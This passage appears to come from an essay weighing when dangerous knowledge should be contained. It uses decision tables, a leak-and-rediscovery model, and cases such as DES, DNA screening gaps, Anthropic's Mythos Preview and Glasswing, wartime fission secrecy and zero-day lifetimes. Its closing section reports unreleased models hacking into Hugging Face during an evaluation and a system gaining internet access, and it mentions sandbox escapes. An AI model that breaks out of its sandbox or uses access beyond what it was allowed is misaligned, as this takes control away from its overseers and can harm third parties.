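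The team now compares its options using rough numbers on the same invented scale as the earlier formula, where a leak does harm of 100. It has spent 5 so far. Five researchers and a reviewer already know about the finding, so there is some chance of a leak whatever the team does next. The choice depends only on future benefits, future costs and any additional chance of a leak.

| Choice | Benefit to come | Cost to come | Added chance of a leak | Value |
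|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 10 | 4 | 10% | −4 |
| Continue under restriction | 9 | 5 | 3% | +1 |
| Narrow the question | 6 | 2 | 1% | +3 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Narrowing the research is the best option. The team will look for the part of the method that makes the model follow instructions, and test it without the part that saves computing. If the two parts can't be separated, continuing under restriction is only slightly better than stopping, and worse if the added chance of a leak is above 4%.

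The money already spent is gone whether the team stops or continues, but it can easily distort this comparison. Someone who feels that stopping would waste the 5 might score stopping at −5, which makes continuing as planned look better at −4. With the 5 counted in both options, stopping leaves the team with −5 and continuing as planned leaves it with −9.

People are more likely to make this mistake when the original decision was their own. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide a company's research money between its divisions. When the division first chosen for funding did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money the second time than students who had inherited the choice.

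The outside reviewer helps because she did not choose the project. The written limits help because the researchers set them before any of them had anything to lose. In month four, a member who wants to carry on can still argue that 10% was too strict, but he has to explain to the reviewer why he only now thinks so. The team can also require that any change to a limit wait until the next checkpoint.

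Written limits don't reduce what the team loses by stopping, so the team has to deal with those losses separately. In this example, the funder agreed at the start that unspent money could go to a second project described in the application. The one doctoral student has a thesis plan with two chapters that don't depend on the new method. If stopping in month four had meant losing the grant and the degree, the researchers would have had a strong reason to find fault with the tests.

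The limits are guesses, because no one knows that a 40% saving is dangerous and a 9% saving is harmless. A team that wants to continue could choose tests that are unlikely to show a gain. The tests may also not measure the kind of danger that appears. Measuring compute savings would have missed emergent misalignment, and would miss a method that made a model's reasoning unreadable. So at each checkpoint, the team should also ask each member separately whether anything they have seen would worry them if another group had it.

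A pause also needs an end date. Without one, the researchers may drift back to the larger runs after a few quiet weeks, or a harmless project may never restart because nobody is responsible for reopening it. The team in the example gives itself until month seven to separate the two parts of the method. If it hasn't done so by then, it has to stop or convince the reviewer to allow more time.

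## When is dangerous knowledge worth having if it is contained?

A team that carries on in secret, or starts a project knowing that it will never publish the result, has to expect some good from knowledge that almost nobody else will have. Kosoy allowed for such cases but did not say how to recognise them. Four conditions seem necessary, or nearly so:

- The knowledge does good even if nobody publishes it.
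- Few people need it, and the team can reach them.
- A leak is unlikely.
- The team can do the good before anyone else finds the same thing.

A flaw in one company's product often meets all four conditions, because only that company has to know about it. The imagined team's method for making chatbots better at mathematics does not, because a university group has no chatbot of its own to improve, and the method helps nobody while only the group knows it. A theory that becomes useful only after hundreds of researchers have worked on it also fails, unless they all belong to the same secret project, as many physicists studying fission did during the Second World War.

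### Why distant rivals make a secret riskier

A simple model shows how leaks and rediscovery work together. Like the earlier formula, it is an illustration and comes from no published source.

Suppose a contained result brings a benefit of v per year. It leaks at a rate of k per year, so k = 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of a leak in any given year. Other people rediscover and publish it at a rate of r per year. A leak does harm of h per year, but only until others would have published the result anyway, because after that the harm would have happened without the team's work.

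If the rates stay constant, the secret lasts 1/(k + r) years on average, which makes the total benefit v/(k + r). The chance that the secret ends in a leak is k/(k + r). When a leak happens, rediscovery is still 1/r years away on average, so a leak costs h/r. Leaving out the cost of the project, the value of having the secret is therefore

v/(k + r) − [k/(k + r)] × (h/r) = (v − hk/r)/(k + r)

and containment pays when v is greater than hk/r. The table uses h = 10 and k = 0.05.

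| Rate of rediscovery (r) | Average wait for rediscovery | Chance that a leak comes first | Expected harm | Containment pays if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 years | 17% | 7 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 33% | 33 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 71% | 357 | 25 |

In this model, a discovery that nobody else is near is the riskiest kind to create, even if it is kept secret, because it has many more years in which to leak and a leak does harm for much longer. If rivals are four years away, a leak brings the danger forward by about four years. If they are fifty years away, the team may be the only reason the danger exists in this generation, and abstaining achieves the most.

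A project may also not be worth starting if rivals would rediscover its result too soon. If v is 3 and the project costs 1, it is worthwhile only when the average wait for rediscovery is between about four months and five and a half years. With a shorter wait, the team has too little time to recover the cost, and with a longer one, the expected harm from a leak is too large.

The model assumes that a secret is as likely to leak in its tenth year as in its first, although the number of people who know it usually grows. It treats leaks and rediscovery as independent, but a rumour might prompt rivals to look for the result. It also assumes that whoever rediscovers the result publishes it. An attacker would more likely use it quietly, and the team might still believe its secret was safe. Finally, the model counts harm per year, which does not suit a single irreversible catastrophe.

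The model often makes containment look worse than it is, because it assumes that the benefit stops when others find the result and that a leak does the same harm whenever it happens. If the team uses its secret to build a defence, the defence remains after the secret is out, and a leak that comes after the defence is ready may do little damage.

### A cipher with an unexplained design

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The US government adopted the resulting cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the cipher, gives an account of it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, and warns readers that he has strong opinions about it.

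By 1974 the IBM team knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders took more than a decade to rediscover. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way, has them encrypted with the secret key, and compares the results. Because the same key encrypts both messages, part of its effect cancels out in the comparison. If certain differences in the output turn up more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use many such pairs to work out the key.

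IBM's designers chose the lookup tables in DES so that no pattern of differences was likely to survive all 16 rounds of scrambling. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later attacked DES by this method, they estimated that they would need to get the machine under attack to encrypt 2^47 messages of their choosing, or about 140 trillion, which made the attack infeasible in practice.

IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. The team had discussed the matter with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which also gave IBM technical advice. Explaining the design would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. According to Coppersmith, revealing it would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

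Only the designers needed this knowledge for it to do good. Every bank that used DES was protected from the attack without knowing it existed. By the time banks were using the cipher, a leak could not have done them much harm, and the protection continued after the attack became public. Some of the ideas reappeared in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir did so soon afterwards.

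People who used other ciphers were less well protected. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* describes how designers produced many similar ciphers after DES from ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. One was FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, which both the 1988 work and Murphy's paper attacked. NTT's designers might have produced something stronger if IBM had published what it knew. Whether this counts against containment depends on whose interests one includes, since the NSA presumably preferred foreign ciphers to be weak.

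The silence also led many people to suspect that IBM had left a hidden weakness in DES, a "trap door" that would let anyone who knew about it read other people's messages. IBM could not explain the design without revealing the attack. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to end this suspicion, some twenty years after the team designed the cipher.

### A gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order can check customers' orders against known hazards. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is the step at which a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. They also explain that AI makes these checks harder, because conventional screening relies largely on similarity to known hazards and AI tools can design working sequences that differ a good deal from anything in nature.

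In 2023 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft began testing whether screening software would catch designs of this kind. They used AI tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of hazardous proteins and ran them through several screening programs, which missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and never made the proteins, so they could not be sure how many would have been dangerous.

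The team told the software makers in confidence and worked with them on a patch. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Wittmann and colleagues published their paper in *Science* only after this work, in October 2025. They left out the sensitive data and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that decides who may see them. It has several tiers of access based on how hazardous the material is, and it asks applicants who they are and why they want the data.

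This case fits the conditions unusually well. A few software makers needed the finding, and each could improve its own program. The study used AI tools that other people also had, so someone else would probably have found the gap soon, and a leak would have made the danger arrive only slightly earlier. Tiered access also lets other scientists check the work, which mattered in the botulinum case.

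After the patch, the programs still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work, and better screening software doesn't help when a company doesn't screen its orders. So the withheld data could still help an attacker, and the non-profit may have to guard it for a long time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided to contain a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company attributes this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic could not have avoided the danger just by declining to start a project on hacking.

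Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. One of the first results was the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed it before the announcement.

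Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the number of serious flaws found by then at more than 10,000. Companies that could repair their own products did well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was a harder problem. Somebody had to confirm each flaw, report it, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the company's May figures for reports and fixes, and the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) has newer ones.

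| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Some of those reports will be mistaken, since Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of them without independent checking. The table also leaves out flaws that companies fixed in their own products.

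Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck judges the figures much more harshly. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual flaws. VulnCheck had already pointed out in September that the ledger and the dashboard disagreed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

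Each real, unfixed flaw is dangerous knowledge, and Anthropic now has thousands of them to guard. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, though Anthropic may have recorded some of the flaws twice.

Anthropic expected only a short lead, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The actual lead may have been even shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* notes that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already publicly available in May, came close to Mythos Preview on most tests of exploiting software flaws.

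Containment was also imperfect from the beginning. On the day of the announcement, members of a private online group used a contractor's credentials to get into Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg. They apparently used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Nobody can revoke access to a leaked idea, but Anthropic could still shut these users out because the model's files had not leaked.

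Access then widened in steps. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In August it made the newer Mythos 5 available through more of its partners. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that it also used the model to scan code for business customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. In November the company released Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

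Widening access was hard to avoid because many people need this knowledge. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. Each new user makes misuse or a leak a little more likely, but anyone left out has to rely on weaker tools. Glasswing clearly helped companies with engineers ready to make repairs. It did less for volunteer projects, because although Anthropic could reach them easily enough, they did not have time to act on what it told them.

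### Research on conscious AI

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a field in which the possible victims are the AI systems themselves. Nobody knows whether an AI system could be conscious. If one could, it might be able to suffer, and a company could make millions of copies of it. Research on the question might help careful people avoid building such systems, but careless people might also use it to build them.

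The philosopher Thomas Metzinger responded to this danger in 2021 by calling for a global moratorium on such research. Butlin and Lappas disagree, because they think some research on AI consciousness is worth doing even though it would generate hazardous information, partly because researchers could protect the sensitive part. They accept that in some areas the information hazards are so great that nobody should do the research, such as work on biological weapons that an international treaty prohibits. Their position is very close to Kosoy's, which includes the word "usually" and an exception for contained knowledge.

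"Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research" proposes five principles that organisations should adopt publicly and voluntarily. An organisation should prioritise research that helps prevent mistreatment of conscious AI systems. It should try to build such a system only if doing so would significantly help with that aim and it can keep any suffering to a minimum. It should proceed gradually, with outside experts advising on whether to continue. It should share what it learns, except for information that would let irresponsible people create conscious systems. Finally, it should avoid overconfident claims that AI systems can or cannot be conscious.

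The case against a moratorium depends on what would happen without the research. Butlin and Lappas argue that companies may create conscious systems by accident while trying to make their products more capable. They cite an existing AI design whose makers unintentionally reproduced parts of a structure that one theory associates with consciousness. If such accidents are likely, abstaining from the research would not prevent the harm and would make it harder to notice. Metzinger's proposed moratorium looks much better if they are very unlikely, because the research itself would then be the main source of danger.

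Butlin and Lappas say little about how an organisation would protect the sensitive part, beyond showing it only to vetted experts and authorities. Many people would also need the protective knowledge, since every company that trains advanced models would have to know what to avoid. But it may be possible to share the protective knowledge without the dangerous knowledge. Suppose a system needs five features to be conscious. A company that knows one of them can avoid building a conscious system by leaving that feature out, while someone who wants to build one needs all five. Researchers could therefore publish one necessary feature and withhold the rest. This would work only if companies can make useful products without that feature.

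### Power over everyone else

People who contain dangerous knowledge gain power over those who lack it, and they usually decide for themselves whether containing it is justified. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic this kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was also vetting researchers and organisations before giving them its stronger tools. A company that either turned down might have had to defend itself with worse tools than its competitors had.

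Governments can take over the power to decide who has access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access to Mythos by early June. Later that month, the US government issued an export order against some of Anthropic's models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost its access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs.

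The holders' judgement is also suspect because they have something to gain. A commentary in the newspaper Mint points out that Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran the tests on it, and benefits if people think it is far ahead of other models. Once the free use ran out, the company would charge partners five times what it charged for its previous model. The commentary still took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a competitor, had joined the project. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

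Such tests can confirm that a model is powerful, but it is much harder to confirm that containing it did any good. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. The number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, but VulnCheck treats it as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger.

The NSA's part in the design of DES shows why it can be reasonable to distrust secrecy even when it does some good. According to a passage quoted in an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher's lookup tables but also tried to persuade it to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. A 64-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 48-bit one, so the shorter key would have helped anyone with enough computers to try every possible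 key. The NSA was protecting the public against one attack while trying to make another easier, and outsiders could not tell which was the reason for its secrecy.

In the model, a holder with a stake in the secret is likely to overestimate v, the secret's yearly value. Suppose a company values its secret at 3 a year, of which 2 is its own profit. If rivals are about four years away, containment is worthwhile only when the secret brings more than 2 a year, so the company will think containment is worthwhile. The secret brings everyone else only 1 a year, which is below that threshold, and they bear most of the harm if it leaks.

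This objection does not show that publishing would be better. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everybody in April, criminals would have had it on the same day as hospitals, and many criminals would have used it sooner. The objection is a stronger reason not to create a secret in the first place, especially one that is useful mainly for gaining an advantage over other people. It is also a reason for holders to let someone else check what they do. Wittmann and colleagues did this most fully, since an outside body now decides who sees their data. Butlin and Lappas want organisations to consult experts whose biases differ from their own. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing, but so far the company has chosen its own partners, subject to the government's orders.

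Holders can also let others check their claims later. For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details that does not reveal them. When the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. IBM and the NSA made no such commitment about DES, so people had to wait for the rediscovery and then for Coppersmith's paper.

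Another safeguard is to set a date when the secrecy ends. By convention, people who find a software flaw publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, and Anthropic follows the same rule. A fixed date stops whoever holds the secret from extending their advantage whenever that is convenient, but it can come too early. If a volunteer has not written a patch by day 90, publishing the details helps attackers before anyone else.

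## How long can dangerous knowledge be contained?

A date for ending secrecy matters only if the secret lasts until then, and every person who learns a secret makes it harder to keep. Conjecture calculated in its policy that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's dangerous secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

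The calculation assumes that whether one of the 30 people talks has nothing to do with whether the others do. But colleagues share managers, training and habits. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which each person keeps the secret with probability 99%, or a careless one, in which that probability is 91%. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 keep the secret rises from 21% to 40%. If either everyone kept the secret or everyone talked, it would be 95%. Conjecture's figures therefore probably overstate the risk of a first leak, but they may understate the risk of further leaks, since someone who hears that a colleague has already talked has less reason to stay quiet.

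The calculation also leaves out time, although Conjecture points out elsewhere in the policy that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. The table is based on the assumption that each person has a 1% chance of letting the secret out each year.

| People who know | Chance it lasts 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 30 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | under 1% | under 0.01% |

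The leak rate of 0.05 a year in the earlier containment formula corresponds to about five such people. For 30 people to have a 90% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, each could leak it only about once in 2,800 years on average.

Conjecture let employees tell a colleague about a secret project only if that colleague needed to know. Ideally, nobody else would know how many such projects there were. The company preferred conversation to writing, partly because shared documents keep deleted text in their version history. It also asked staff not to make exceptions for romantic partners, since everyone on the project would then have to judge whether everyone else's partner was trustworthy. These rules were meant to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to a later policy.

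### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a secret across several countries, though they had no authority over most of the people involved. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction sets off more, since 1933. As the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

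In January 1939 Szilard, by now in New York, learned that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, but he did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which could split more atoms.

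The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay publication. When Fermi saw the French paper, he thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

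At the end of March the physicist Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled Paris with a plan. Researchers would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and so did a competing group in Washington.

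Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues feared that others would publish first and leave them without money for research on nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community. They also doubted that anyone could prevent manuscripts in circulation from reaching Germany, and a news release had misled them into thinking that the Washington group had already announced their result.

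In April the French team published an estimate of the number of neutrons, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Weart concludes that the French results prompted official research programmes in both countries.

According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, although the French believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on the question. The work required ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and few laboratories had all three. An agreement between the two teams might therefore have delayed the result for some time, but nobody in Paris had a good way of knowing this.

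### How American physicists censored themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists did not. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a finished doctoral thesis. He thought young physicists who made this sacrifice should receive extra pay. In April a US government committee on uranium met, but Szilard got no more from it than an admiral's suggestion that the scientists might censor themselves.

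Two months later the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of the University of California, Berkeley. It described the first step towards making plutonium, which turned out to be usable in bombs. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Szilard knew of it because a Princeton physicist had sent him a paper predicting the rest of the process. Szilard had persuaded the physicist to withhold that paper, and it stayed secret, but this also meant that McMillan and Abelson had no warning that their own result was sensitive.

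Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, although no law required anyone to take part.

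Breit succeeded partly because he needed only American editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed Joliot's agreement. The war also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier, but German troops were now defeating France. When Berkeley scientists discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted their findings to the *Physical Review* but withheld the details until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021).

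### The graphite measurement

The most important number withheld may have been the measure of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption and found it was very low, which made graphite, a form of carbon, a promising moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to settle the matter, asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

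In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany had better reasons for its decision. Bothe's graphite contained more impurities than any that Fermi's team considered, so it was impractical. By 1942 the German army knew about the impurities but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The raw material was also scarce, and the steel industry needed it. The Americans eventually succeeded because they found an unusually pure source. Park and colleagues think Fermi's figure was close to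 the modern value only because of errors in his experiment. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got a result about 60% higher.

If this is right, publishing the figure would have helped Germany less than Weart supposed. German physicists would have had more reason to believe that pure carbon worked, but they would still have had no pure graphite. But they might have started looking for impurities earlier, before the army lost interest. Even a much better reactor design might not have led to a German bomb. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker found that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, because its officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons to be ready in time for the war.

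The secrecy also kept information from friendly scientists. French physicists who had escaped to England favoured heavy water too, and the British followed their lead.

### What a missing paper reveals

Readers could still notice that the papers Breit was withholding had stopped appearing. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, looked through recent foreign journals during the war and found nothing on fission. He correctly inferred, as Pais (1990) recounts in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, that scientists abroad were working on something in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to act.

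It is less clear how much difference the letter made. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, believed it may have played some role. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* connects Flerov's recall from the front in 1943 with intelligence reports that confirmed the Western work. Flerov inferred from the missing papers that there was a secret, but the Soviet government probably relied more on its spies.

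The more often people have published on a topic, the more a reader can learn from their silence. If a topic averages five papers a month, arriving at random, the chance of a month with none is about 0.7%. If it averages one paper a year, a year with none is unremarkable, because the chance is about 37%. Someone like Flerov could therefore notice a team going quiet halfway through a series of papers, but not a team that never published on a new topic. This is another reason to think about secrecy before the work starts.

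Other absences can also give a secret away. One commenter on Kosoy's post said that it is easier to hide a bomb's design than the fact that top physicists keep disappearing. An AI company gives rivals a similar clue if it suddenly stops a prolific researcher from publishing.

Some readers miss such clues. In 1945 the Allies secretly recorded captured German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), one of them apparently told the physicist Werner Heisenberg he was surprised that they had known nothing of the American preparations. The article draws only cautious conclusions from such remarks, but the German scientists had as much reason as Flerov to wonder about the missing papers.

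### The Progressive

Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that after the war many Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". In autumn 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who also disliked secrecy, set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Its scientists were highly capable, but they also had information from spies, so those four years do not show how long the secret would have lasted without leaks.

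The hydrogen bomb led to a more famous dispute. In 1978 Howard Morland, an activist who opposed nuclear weapons, decided to expose what he considered the last secret of how the bomb worked, to encourage ordinary citizens to question official statements. According to a Wikipedia passage quoted in a comment on Kosoy's post, Morland got most of his ideas from easily available sources, including drawings in an encyclopedia. He also interviewed former weapons scientists.

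The American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Morland's article in 1979, but a draft reached the US Department of Energy, which asked a court to block publication. The department argued that Morland had probably used classified sources, and that even if he had not, the law made such information secret from the moment anyone produced it. The case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had printed some of the supposed secrets years before. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

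Officials normally avoided commenting on claims about nuclear secrets. Going to court led many readers to conclude that Morland was at least partly right, and it brought national attention to an article in a small magazine. Officials may not have had a good alternative, because the article would have appeared unopposed if they had said nothing. They were trying to contain a combination of facts after most of the separate facts were public.

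The commenter thought AI researchers might have an easier time, because their field produces more papers than anyone can read. A team with a slightly worrying result could publish it without publicity, or even under a pseudonym, and few people would notice. Another commenter objected that software might identify the author from the writing style, and that this discovery would attract more attention than an ordinary paper. Since that exchange in 2020, AI systems have become able to search and summarise large numbers of papers, so an obscure publication probably offers less protection than it did.

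### How long software flaws stay secret

Unlike these historical cases, secret software flaws are numerous enough to study statistically. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so cannot fix. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 of them in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Their data came from a private group that had found ways to exploit the flaws and kept them secret.

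On average, a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after the group found it. About a quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted which flaws would last. They also estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a typical year. They calculated this figure differently from the lifetimes, so it can't be used to work out the average lifetime.

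Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure the same year in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. Between 15% and 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only when it became public, so they missed cases in which a second group also kept the flaw secret. Herr and colleagues counted only flaws that someone had reported to the software's developers, which are probably easier to find than unreported ones. As estimates for all flaws, Ablon and Bogart's figure is therefore likely to be too low and Herr and colleagues' too high.

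The flaws themselves were also different. People who sell or use exploits want flaws that will stay hidden, while browsers attract many researchers, some of whom earn rewards for reporting problems. A team's estimate of how long its own secret will last depends on which situation is closer to its own. An AI method that every company is looking for resembles a flaw in a popular browser, because many people are looking for both.

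The choice of estimate can change a decision. In the earlier containment formula, faster rediscovery lowers the yearly benefit a secret needs to bring, because a leak then does harm for less time before others would have published the result anyway. With that example's numbers, and leaving out the project's cost, the benefit must exceed about 8.8 a year at RAND's rate of rediscovery, but only about 2.5 to 3.3 at the higher rates. Both studies predate AI systems that can find thousands of flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview did, so this kind of secret probably has a shorter lifetime now.

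### AI methods and model weights

An AI company has to protect the ideas in its employees' heads as well as the files on its computers. When an engineer moves to a competitor, the law may stop her from taking code, but she will still remember which approaches failed, and this can save her new employer months of experiments. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies are now close rivals. Both are based in California, where employers generally cannot enforce contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. DeepSeek released a competing model soon after OpenAI released o1, which suggests that a rival may not even need a former employee.

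Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief does not need to understand how the developer made it, and can train it further to weaken its safeguards. But unlike ideas, weights are large files, so a company can keep them on a few guarded machines, limit how fast data can leave them, and record who opens the files.

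These measures do not help once the weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and anyone could download them. The approved group was large, and any member could copy the files.

### Models that act outside their limits

Unlike a bomb design locked in a safe, an AI model can take actions while its developer tests or uses it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), OpenAI later paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal system gained limited access to the internet.

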